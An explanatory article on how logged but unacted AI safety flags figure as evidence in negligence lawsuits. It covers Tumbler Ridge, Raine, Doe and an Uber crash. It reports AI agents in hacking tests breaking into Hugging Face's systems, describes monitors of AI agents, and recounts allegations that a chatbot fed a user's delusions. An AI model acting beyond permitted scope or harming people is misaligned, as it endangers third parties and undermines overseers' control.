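# Logged but Unacted Safety Signals as Evidence in AI Incident Liability

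## What is a logged but unacted safety signal?

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually monitor them with other software, which reads what users type, what the system answers and any actions the system takes on its own. A safety signal, or flag, is a warning from this software or from a person that an AI system or its user may cause harm. The company also keeps a log, a time-stamped record of what the system did, what the software flagged and what people decided.

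An unacted signal is a recorded flag that drew no response, or a response that left the flagged danger in place. Many such flags are false positives, with no real danger behind them. But sometimes harm follows, and the injured people or their families sue the operator, the company that runs the AI system and its monitoring. Statutes may call that company a provider, developer or deployer. The log then becomes evidence in the lawsuit, which is usually for negligence, meaning that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care and caused harm by failing to do so.

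Lawyers can read the same log entry as a plain warning that the company ignored, or as one alarm among thousands that looks important only in hindsight. Telling these apart depends a good deal on what happened inside the company between the flag and the harm.

### How a flag moves through a company

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags ChatGPT content, starting with automated tools. These include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as "violent threat"), AI models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports and notices from outsiders as sources of flags.

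In a hypothetical case, a user writes to a chatbot over several evenings about attacking a former workplace. A classifier scores the latest message 0.86 for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company flags conversations for human review when a score exceeds a threshold of 0.80, so the software queues this one. If the threshold had been 0.90, the score would still be in the log, but nobody would have read the conversation.

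Lowering the threshold can produce more flags than reviewers can read. Suppose a threshold of 0.80 produces 500 flags a day and the reviewers can read 600. At 0.60, the same classifier might produce 2,000, and 1,400 would go unread each day unless the company hired more reviewers or added another filter before the queue. Companies therefore use triage, which means sorting flags by urgency to decide which ones get human attention and what happens next.

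A reviewer then opens the case. At OpenAI, the reviewer considers the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated tools can detect a worrying phrase but miss the intent behind it. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a breach of the company's rules, or escalate it for closer review. Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured risk criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. Passing a case to the police or another outside authority is called a referral.

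OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes the typical response to problematic content as a warning to the user or a block on the model's answer, with bans in "a very limited set of circumstances". A machine can issue a warning or a block without anyone reviewing the case, so a log may record a response but no human judgement.

Adding a human reviewer does not always help much either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, observes that monitoring gives limited protection when it detects a problem too late, or when the people in charge lack the information, time or authority to intervene. In the invented case, a reviewer who sees one message out of forty lacks information, one who has to clear sixty cases an hour lacks time, and one who can close accounts but cannot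 call the police lacks authority.

Each step leaves a record. Companies differ in what they keep, but the entries typically hold something like the following.

| Step | What happens | What the record typically contains |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software scores a message or action | Time; account or session; the content or a link to it; category and score; version of the classifier |
| Queue | The score crosses the threshold and the case waits | Threshold then in force; priority; time of entry; time somebody opened it |
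| Review | A person reads the case in context | Reviewer's identity; material opened; notes; recommendation |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a response | Decision-maker; choice; reason; the rule or criterion applied |
| Action | The company carries out the choice | Warning, block, closure, shutdown or referral; time; any later appeal or reopening |

The reasons for a decision are often recorded outside the log, in emails or messages between staff. The official entry may read "closed, no action" while a chat thread from the same afternoon contains the whole argument. A missing review note is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody read the case or that somebody read it in a hurry and closed it without writing anything.

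### Four kinds of inaction

"The company did nothing" can describe four quite different histories, and they differ in what they reveal about the company's care.

An *unseen flag* is one that no person ever read. Its score may have fallen below the threshold, a later filter may have discarded it, or it may have sat in the queue until after the harm. Several automated stages can come between the first alarm and a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four for the company's internal AI systems: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If any of these stages can close a case by itself, the log will contain flags that no employee knew about. The company choices left to examine are then the ones about thresholds and staffing, which were made long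 before the flag.

A *dismissed flag* is one that a reviewer examined and decided needed no action. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident gives an example. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) during a test of their hacking ability. On-call staff investigated, traced the activity to the test, and advised that the run could continue. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in such tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

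Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quotes OpenAI's concession that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The qualification is fair. OpenAI had also halted and restarted its cyber tests between the alert and the break-in, so we cannot assume that a different answer on 27 June would have prevented what followed. The record does establish that people examined the warning and made a choice, and a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable given the information they had.

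An *overruled recommendation* arises when someone inside the company calls for action and someone with more authority refuses. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report on two OpenAI employees. Months before the break-in, they emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no further security measures followed. The newspaper viewed the messages. Because the employees were concerned about monitoring in general rather than one alert, their warning was broader than a typical flag but less specific about what would go wrong. Still, such an exchange puts both opinions on record together, so the company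 can hardly argue later that nobody had thought of the danger.

The last kind is the *partial response*, in which the company acted but the danger remained. The standard example is closing an account. This ends one person's use of one service under one name, but the person remains free, may open another account, and may be unknown to anyone who could intervene. OpenAI acknowledges that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. As evidence, a partial response shows that the company took the flag seriously enough to act, which helps its argument that it took care but weakens any claim that it saw nothing to worry about.

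One case can belong to more than one of these kinds. Before the 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI closed an account belonging to the attacker without telling the police, its vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to a Canadian minister. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits allege executives overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, and that the company denies this.

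### Three settings

What an operator could have done about a flag depends on what it was watching.

In the first setting, a provider flags a user as dangerous. The company knows this person only online, often under a name it cannot check, and controls only their account. To do more, it has to tell someone else, such as a parent or the police, which means disclosing private conversations based on a judgement that may be wrong.

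In the second, a monitor flags a fault or misbehaviour in the AI system itself, which the operator can generally switch off. OpenAI has run such a monitor over its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts for people to examine, according to *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. Because the review happens after the session, the agent has already acted when the flag arrives, so the flag can only prevent a repetition or limit the damage.

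After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed how it handles uncertain alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, a run continued until somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. An operator can adopt such a rule for its own software fairly easily, but it cannot pause a user, who can keep acting after an account is closed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping may be unsafe even for machines, since a robot that halts while balancing or carrying a load can do harm.

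The third setting is a business that uses AI to monitor something else, such as a hospital that scores patients for the risk of sudden deterioration or a bank that scores payments for signs of fraud. The flag concerns a patient or a payment, and the AI system itself may be working perfectly. The useful response is ordinary professional work, such as a nurse going to the bedside or a clerk holding the transfer and calling the customer. Two companies may each hold part of the record, because a vendor often supplies the software while the hospital or bank receives the alerts. The business also tends to have a relationship with the person at risk, whereas a chatbot company has none with a stranger whom one of its users may attack.

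### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is part of civil law, in which one party sues another, usually for money. Courts in common-law countries such as Canada, England and the United States commonly divide a negligence claim into four elements, and the claimant must prove all of them.

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care. A log might show that the company had taken on the work of watching for this danger, or could tell who was at risk.
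- Breach: the defendant fell short of what a reasonable party would have done in its position. A log might show what staff had read, how long the flag waited, and which responses they considered.
- Causation: the breach brought about the harm. A log might show whether enough time remained after the flag for a response that would have prevented it.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises. A log rarely proves the injury itself, though it might fix when and how the harmful event unfolded.

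The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. The claimant must show that each element is more likely true than not, which Canadian and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. If the judge or jury finds the two sides' accounts of a necessary fact equally likely, the claimant has not proved that fact.

The claimant must show that a careful company would, more likely than not, have acted. The claimant need not show that an attack was likely, because even a 5 per cent chance of a killing might well oblige a careful company to act. The score in the log therefore can't be read as a measure of whether the claimant has met this standard. A classifier's score of 0.86 does not even mean an 86 per cent chance that the user will attack someone, unless somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes and found that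 they match.

Proving one element of a claim does not prove another. Suppose the log in the invented case shows that a reviewer opened the conversation at 9.40 a.m., understood it, and closed it without telling anyone. That is strong evidence of breach, but if the attack began at 9.45 in a town the company could not have identified, the claim probably still fails on causation.

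## What do the current AI cases say about ignored flags?

The best-known lawsuits over ignored flags are all against OpenAI, and they are at an early stage. No ruling reported so far addresses whether the company was negligent. Most of the detail comes from the claimants' legal complaints, and claimants rarely have the company's log when they write them. Some facts are firmer because OpenAI has stated them. An older case, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, is a useful comparison because federal investigators had the car's data and published their findings.

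### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI agrees that it had flagged her about eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken its rules and banned the account in June 2025. It decided against a referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.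 Human reviewers had therefore seen the flag and considered the step that the claimants say the company should have taken.

Because that threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, a reviewer who applied it strictly would have had to close a case in which a user seemed to mean what they wrote but gave no date. The eight months that passed before the attack suggest that "imminent" may have been the harder test to meet. This helps OpenAI much more on whether staff followed the rule than on whether the rule was sensible. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, explaining that a user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. It is unclear whether a court would let the claimants use that concession.

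After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return failed to identify. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary's letter mentions no flag on the second account. If the log contains one, it could matter more than the flag on the first account, because it would have come closer to the attack and concerned someone the company had already banned for violence. Without one, the claimants would have to argue that the company's detection was careless, rather than that it ignored a warning.

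The main factual dispute is about what the reviewers recommended in June 2025. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the claimants' allegation that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Some of the lawsuits also allege that executives overruled the staff, which OpenAI denies. O'Leary's letter doesn't resolve this because it gives the company's conclusion but not who reached it. The statement that "we did not identify" such planning would still describe the outcome even if two reviewers had urged a referral and a third person had found that the threshold was not met.

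The review notes and staff messages should show which version is right. A written recommendation to call the police would help the claimants by showing that employees reading the conversation saw the danger. It would not prove that refusing was unreasonable, because the person who refused may have seen many similar cases come to nothing or may have given more weight to the user's privacy.

### The fight over where and whether to try the case

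In early September 2026, thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, as The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November there were 41 suits, including one from the provincial government and one from the local school district. The number of suits is weak evidence of the strength of the case, because they largely concern the same flag and the same decision, but it raises the stakes of any finding about what the reviewers knew.

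The suits are in a federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss them, arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear them instead. It said the shooting involved the province's police, schools, mental-health treatment and firearms rules, and that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days after that report, the province announced its own suit in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*), which probably makes it harder to argue that the province's interests require a trial in British Columbia.

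The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. Each side has a point about the evidence. For a claim about a signal that no one acted on, the most important witnesses on breach are the people who can explain what happened to the flag, and they are mostly in California. Witnesses to the attack, and to what the police might have done with a tip, are mostly in British Columbia and may matter more for causation.

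On 18 November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on broader grounds. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot. In ruling on such a motion, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling that lets the suits proceed would therefore not establish that two reviewers recommended a referral, and the court may never decide that question if it dismisses the suits on these grounds.

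Neither set of motions had a reported decision by 5 December 2026. The latest ruling, on 3 December, concerned public access to the attacker's chat logs. In it, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley described ChatGPT's responses to the attacker as "a central issue in these cases", The Canadian Press reports. The claims therefore cover more than the failure to act on a flag, and the free-speech defence seems to fit the chatbot's responses better than it fits a decision not to call the police.

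### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging among other things that the company's own monitoring had recorded the danger for months. They rely on scores that accumulated over that time, whereas the argument in the Tumbler Ridge case is over one decision about one account.

According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor told anyone who could have stepped in.

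Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50 per cent or less, so a company that sent only the more confident flags to a person would not have reviewed them. But a threshold of 90 per cent would still have left 23 messages, all from one teenager's account, and a reviewer would have needed to open only one of them to find the rest of the conversation. If the company could group flags by account, the common defence that a warning was lost among thousands of others is therefore weaker here than it would be for a single high score. It is unclear how many other accounts showed the same pattern. If a very large number of users had as many high scores, and most of them were in no danger, the Raines' figures would look less exceptional and the reviewers' task would be much harder.

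It also matters when the scores were produced. The parents allege that OpenAI's system tracked the conversations in real time, which would mean the flags were in the company's log before the death. If someone instead produced the scores by running the messages through a classifier afterwards, they would show what the technology could detect but not what the company had recorded. The timestamps in the log can be used to determine which happened.

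OpenAI replied in a court filing in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It denied that the chatbot caused his death and said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it. The 377 figure counts messages that a classifier flagged, while the 100 figure counts replies in which ChatGPT recommended help, so the difference between them is not the number of warnings ignored, though it is sometimes treated as such. A single reply might follow several flagged messages, and ChatGPT might have given some of the replies without any flag.

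If both counts are right, the case is a partial response, and the number of replies raises the question of why the company relied on the same response for so long. No one has established whether any employee read the flags before Raine died. If nobody did, they were also unseen flags.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and put them on hold until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases." Coordination lets one judge manage related cases, but it does not decide whether the flags were real or whether OpenAI should have acted on them.

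### Doe v. OpenAI

In the third lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI locked out a dangerous user, her former boyfriend, and then let him back in. She says he became delusional through long use of ChatGPT and used it to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts.

The *Complaint* (2026) filed by her law firm, Edelson PC, sets out the sequence. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told the user that it was deactivating his account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. On 29 August it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and had restored it. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its emails.

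Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account on the second day and decided that the ban was a mistake. If so, this is an unusually stark example of a dismissed flag, because the company had already acted on the warning and then reversed its response. But Doe has no direct access to the chat logs. She knows about the exchange because the user copied her into his emails with OpenAI, and the emails quoted in the complaint do not show who reviewed the account or what they read. Software may have handled part of the process, or the reviewer may have found that the original flag was a false positive.

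The complaint is weak on the same point. In its opening pages, Doe's lawyers say the reviewer restored an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The title comes from a screenshot that the user sent Doe on about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the restoration. Later in the complaint, the lawyers use the same title as evidence that the danger kept growing after he regained access. Both claims could be true if the conversation began in August and continued, but if it began in September, the reviewer could not have seen it. The log would quickly settle this, but a claimant has to guess at such details until the company hands over its records.

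Doe's own warning is better documented. The user had already emailed OpenAI's safety team to complain about his subscription, and had included a link to one of the reports naming her. The company answered with advice on logging in. On 13 November Doe wrote to the company herself. She identified the user by name and email address, called him her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT against her, and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the next day that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. Doe says she heard nothing more.

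This second signal came from a person and identified both the user and his target, whereas the August flag was for a category of danger that does not obviously include stalking one woman. Edelson PC argues that the two are connected, because prosecutors later charged the user with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court could still find the August flag too general to warn of harm to Doe but the November report specific enough. The timing also helps her case, because by her account the threats of physical harm began in late December, more than six weeks after her report, which gave the company time to act. It is less certain that a ban would have stopped the user, since he could also call and text her.

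The police arrested him in January 2026, and a court later found him unfit to stand trial. In April another order required his release because the state had not moved him to a mental-health facility in time. Doe sued on 9 April, claiming negligence, defective design and "negligent entrustment", which broadly means giving something dangerous to someone you know, or should know, is unfit to have it. The next day OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

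On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the user's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order deals with an immediate risk and does not decide who was at fault. A writer at the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), asked whether it mattered that the user was not a party to the case and so could not assert his own right to free speech. An operator that bans someone on a stranger's word faces a similar problem, because the banned person may have a different version of events.

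### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

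The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it did not determine in time that she was crossing into the car's path. It identified a collision course only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

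The software detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognise it as a hazard until 1.2 seconds before. Only that later recognition was a useful flag, so the data don't show that the system failed to act on a known hazard for the full 5.6 seconds. Uber's own pause took up most of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, received no alert until a fifth of a second before the impact, which was too late for anyone to respond.

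The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. The company had made the choices behind these failings long before the car hit Herzberg. The one-second pause resembles a high threshold, since both reduce false positives but delay or lose some real warnings. Nobody could review the Tempe warning in that second, but OpenAI had months to reconsider the Tumbler Ridge account, so the claimants there can criticise a decision that people made about a particular warning.

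Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and no trial tested whether the company had been negligent. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Where each case falls among the four kinds of inaction

| Case | Kind of inaction | Admitted, or found by investigators | Alleged or disputed | Status |
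|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Partial response; also an overruled recommendation, if the claimants are right | Automated detection, human review and a ban in June 2025; no referral; a second account found after the attack | Whether two reviewers urged a referral and executives overruled them | 41 suits in federal court in California; no reported decision on the motions to dismiss by 5 December 2026 |
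| Raine | Partial response; also unseen flags, if nobody read them | OpenAI's own position is that ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times | 377 flagged messages, 23 of them above 90 per cent; whether ChatGPT caused the death | One of the coordinated cases in California's state courts, which a judge put on hold in February 2026 until the assignment of a trial judge |
| Doe | Dismissed flag in August 2025, if a person reviewed it; unacted report from Doe in November | OpenAI suspended the relevant accounts after Doe sued | Who restored the account and what they had read; whether anyone followed up Doe's report | Filed in April 2026; temporary order kept the account locked until a hearing on 6 May |
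| Tempe | Unseen flag until the last 0.2 seconds, then a response too late to help | Detection 5.6 seconds before impact; collision course identified at 1.2 seconds; one-second pause | No trial tested Uber's negligence | Settlement with family members; no charges against Uber; operator's guilty plea in 2023 |

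## Does a flag in a log mean that the company knew?

A company can know of a danger in more than one legal sense. It has actual knowledge if it was aware of the danger, and constructive knowledge if a court treats it as aware because a reasonable company in its position would have been. It is wilfully blind if it believes that the danger probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it.

Claimants in negligence cases can usually rely on constructive knowledge, because carelessness includes failing to notice what a careful company would have noticed. Evidence of actual knowledge still makes a claim much stronger. It can also allow a court to award punitive damages to punish the defendant, in addition to compensation for the claimant.

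### What the three tests require

The US Supreme Court's *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020) distinguishes actual from constructive knowledge. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of his retirement plans over investments in hedge funds and other costly assets. He had three years to sue from the date he gained "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The managers had disclosed the investments in emails and on a website more than three years before he sued, and according to their records he had visited the site repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reading the disclosures.

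The justices held unanimously that people have actual knowledge of information only if they have in fact become aware of it, so receiving it without reading it is not necessarily enough. Constructive knowledge extends to what "a reasonably diligent person would have learned".

The ruling interprets a time limit in a pensions statute, so it does not bind a court hearing a negligence claim against an AI company. But its reasoning fits an unseen flag, where the company received a warning but no employee was aware of it. Intel's data showed that Sulyma had visited the site, but not that he had read the documents there. A review log may likewise show that an employee opened a case, but not how much of it they read. The Supreme Court noted that a party can also prove awareness through testimony and circumstantial evidence. A court might believe a reviewer who denied knowing what was in a conversation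 if they had closed the case after four seconds, but would be unlikely to if they had typed a summary of it.

The leading American authority on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Such a defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not.

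Suppose reviewers tell a manager that one user is probably planning an attack, and the manager removes that account from the queue so that nobody reads any more of it. That would probably meet both requirements. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 because the reviewers cannot keep up probably would not, even if the company is nearly certain that the discarded flags include a few dangerous users, because it would have no such belief about any particular account. A court could still find the change careless, and an email explaining that the purpose was to keep bad cases off the record would make it look much worse.

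### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it what its people know. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this rule in American criminal law to a 1909 Supreme Court decision that a company may be held to know what its agents know when they act within their authority. If a reviewer read a conversation as part of the job, the company generally knew what the reviewer knew, even if no manager heard about it. The same reasoning would cover the support employee who answered Jane Doe's report, whether or not that employee could ban anyone.

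Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, contrasts this approach with the narrower identification doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts look to the company's "directing mind and will", usually its most senior people, so a junior reviewer's knowledge would not be enough to show that the company knew.

What a company knew is harder to establish when several employees each knew only some of the facts. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal appeal. On 31 occasions, a customer had cashed two to four cheques with a single teller and received more than $10,000 in total. The bank was legally required to report cash transactions of that size but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank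 knew all three parts.

The bank objected that this instruction invited the jury to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The appeals court disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among departments, and that a company should not escape liability because no single employee had combined that knowledge.

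The case is a weaker precedent for adding up knowledge than this language suggests, because the prosecution also had good evidence that individual employees knew the whole rule. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from a head teller. An internal memo and the branch manual both covered multiple transactions, and an auditor had discussed the duty with two head tellers. The jury could therefore have found knowledge without adding up what different employees knew. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the doctrine as appearing only sporadically in the case law.

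The idea might apply to OpenAI in the Doe case. Perhaps nobody at the company knew about both the August ban and Doe's November report. If a court combined the two, it would treat the company as having known that a man it had once banned over mass-casualty content was now harassing an identifiable person.

Doe may not need the doctrine, though. The bank objected that it faced a criminal conviction for poor internal communication, but in a negligence suit that failure may be what the claimant is complaining about. Doe could argue that a careful company would have looked up the account's history when her report arrived, which is an argument about constructive knowledge.

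The collective knowledge doctrine is also of limited use when no one saw the flag. The jury in Bank of New England was told to add up what the bank's *employees* knew, and a classifier is not an employee. A score that no one read therefore adds nothing to what the company knew under this doctrine.

### A score that nobody read

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a court should use the score anyway. They want courts to trace responsibility for AI systems back to people by examining what a system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. The system's predictions would serve as evidence of what its developer could foresee.

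1. Courts already use a company's internal risk assessments to show which dangers it knew about or could have known about.
2. Many AI systems produce risk assessments too, such as confidence scores and logged warnings. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, gives content a score in each of several categories.
3. These records are therefore evidence of what a reasonable company with the same tool would have foreseen.
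4. A developer that built the tool and profited from it can't credibly call a danger unforeseeable when the tool predicted it.

Case law supports the first step well. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court considered the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was liable to rupture when the car was hit from behind. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case for its use of Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew of the risk. In *Toole v. Baxter* (2000), a federal appeal court held that a manufacturer's internal study of the risks of breast implants was admissible to show that the company had notice of those risks. Mukherjee and Chang also cite a 2001 decision in which internal documents about contamination from a petrol additive established that oil companies could foresee the contamination.

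People at Ford wrote the cost-benefit analyses, so at least a few employees understood them. A classifier, however, can log thousands of scores a day that nobody reads. The old cases therefore apply very well to a reviewer's note or an email to an executive, but they provide less support for treating an unread score as notice.

Mukherjee and Chang can correctly reply that constructive knowledge has never required anyone to have read the information, but a claimant still has to show that a reasonable company would have read this score. If far more flags arrived that day than reviewers could handle, the company may have had a good reason to start with others. But if the score was among the highest of the month and went unread for three weeks, a claimant can argue that any careful company would have opened it.

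The article argues that logged assessments "can constitute probative evidence" of what a reasonable company would have foreseen, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. This claim is persuasive and would require courts to change very little. In a footnote, the article makes a stronger claim, that a developer is charged with constructive knowledge of any risk its own tool surfaced, and that its duty grows as the tool gets better at prediction. Under that rule, a company that flagged thousands of users would be treated as knowing that each one was dangerous, even though the great majority were not.

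Even under the ambitious version, the claimant would not win on the log alone. Mukherjee and Chang still require separate proof of causation and damage, and they find no fault where neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions had identified the risk.

### Can knowledge be measured?

Perrier proposes to replace part of this argument with arithmetic. The idea is that a company knows a fact to the extent that it can establish the fact quickly and reliably. Each method of finding out gets a score between 0 and 1:

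score = 1 ÷ (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

Here T is the expected time or cost of the method, τ (tau) is a reference time that suits the context, and ε (epsilon) is the method's total error rate, which combines errors in finding the records, in any AI-generated summary of them, and in checking the result. If those errors are independent, ε equals 1 minus the product of the three success rates. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and a court would treat the company as knowing the fact if that score reached a chosen threshold.

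Suppose that, in the invented case of the user who writes about attacking a former workplace, the company could gather the user's messages and have a trained reviewer assess them in 10 minutes, and the reference time is 60 minutes. The speed term is 1 ÷ (1 + 10/60), or about 0.86. If the search misses relevant messages 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of cases and there is no AI summary, the reliability term is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The product of the two terms is about 0.73. A court would find that the company knew if the threshold were 0.6, but not if it were 0.8.

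Perrier would also add a margin of error to allow for limited testing. An error rate of 10 per cent measured on 1,000 past cases would become about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The proposal then uses these terms to define the legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a method that met a high threshold, and constructive knowledge if it could have run a good enough method but did not. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a check that would have taken little effort and given a nearly certain answer. It is reckless if it relied on a method despite clear evidence that the method was unreliable. Negligence is a broader failure to maintain systems that can detect important risks.

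This helps in one respect, because it takes into account how much work it would have been to find out. If the Raines' figures are right, a reviewer could have opened one of their son's highest-scoring messages in a few minutes, so it is harder to excuse the company's ignorance by saying that finding out would have been difficult.

Perrier's definition of actual knowledge is much less convincing. In one example, a manufacturer gains actual knowledge of a possible defect when an automated check finds that a medical device is failing at twice the permitted rate. The example does not require anyone to have read the result, which is hard to reconcile with *Sulyma*, in which the Supreme Court required awareness in fact. An unread result from a reliable check is a strong case of constructive knowledge, and calling it actual knowledge would erase a distinction that courts still use.

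The other difficulty is that the outcome depends on the thresholds and the reference time, which the model does not supply. Perrier leaves the thresholds to future research. The paper tested the model in a simulation with 62 invented documents, comparing an imaginary firm that used keyword search with another that used a language model. The simulation shows that the calculation can be done, but a judge would still have to decide how much knowledge is enough.

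### Reasons to doubt that a high score is knowledge

A score is the result of a calculation rather than a belief that a person holds. Perrier concedes part of this point, writing that raw probability scores "are not, by themselves, beliefs that the law should credit". He suggests calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them to match real outcomes. One common measure of the mismatch, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If only 30 per cent of messages with scores near 0.90 turned out to be genuine threats, the gap for that group would be about 0.60.

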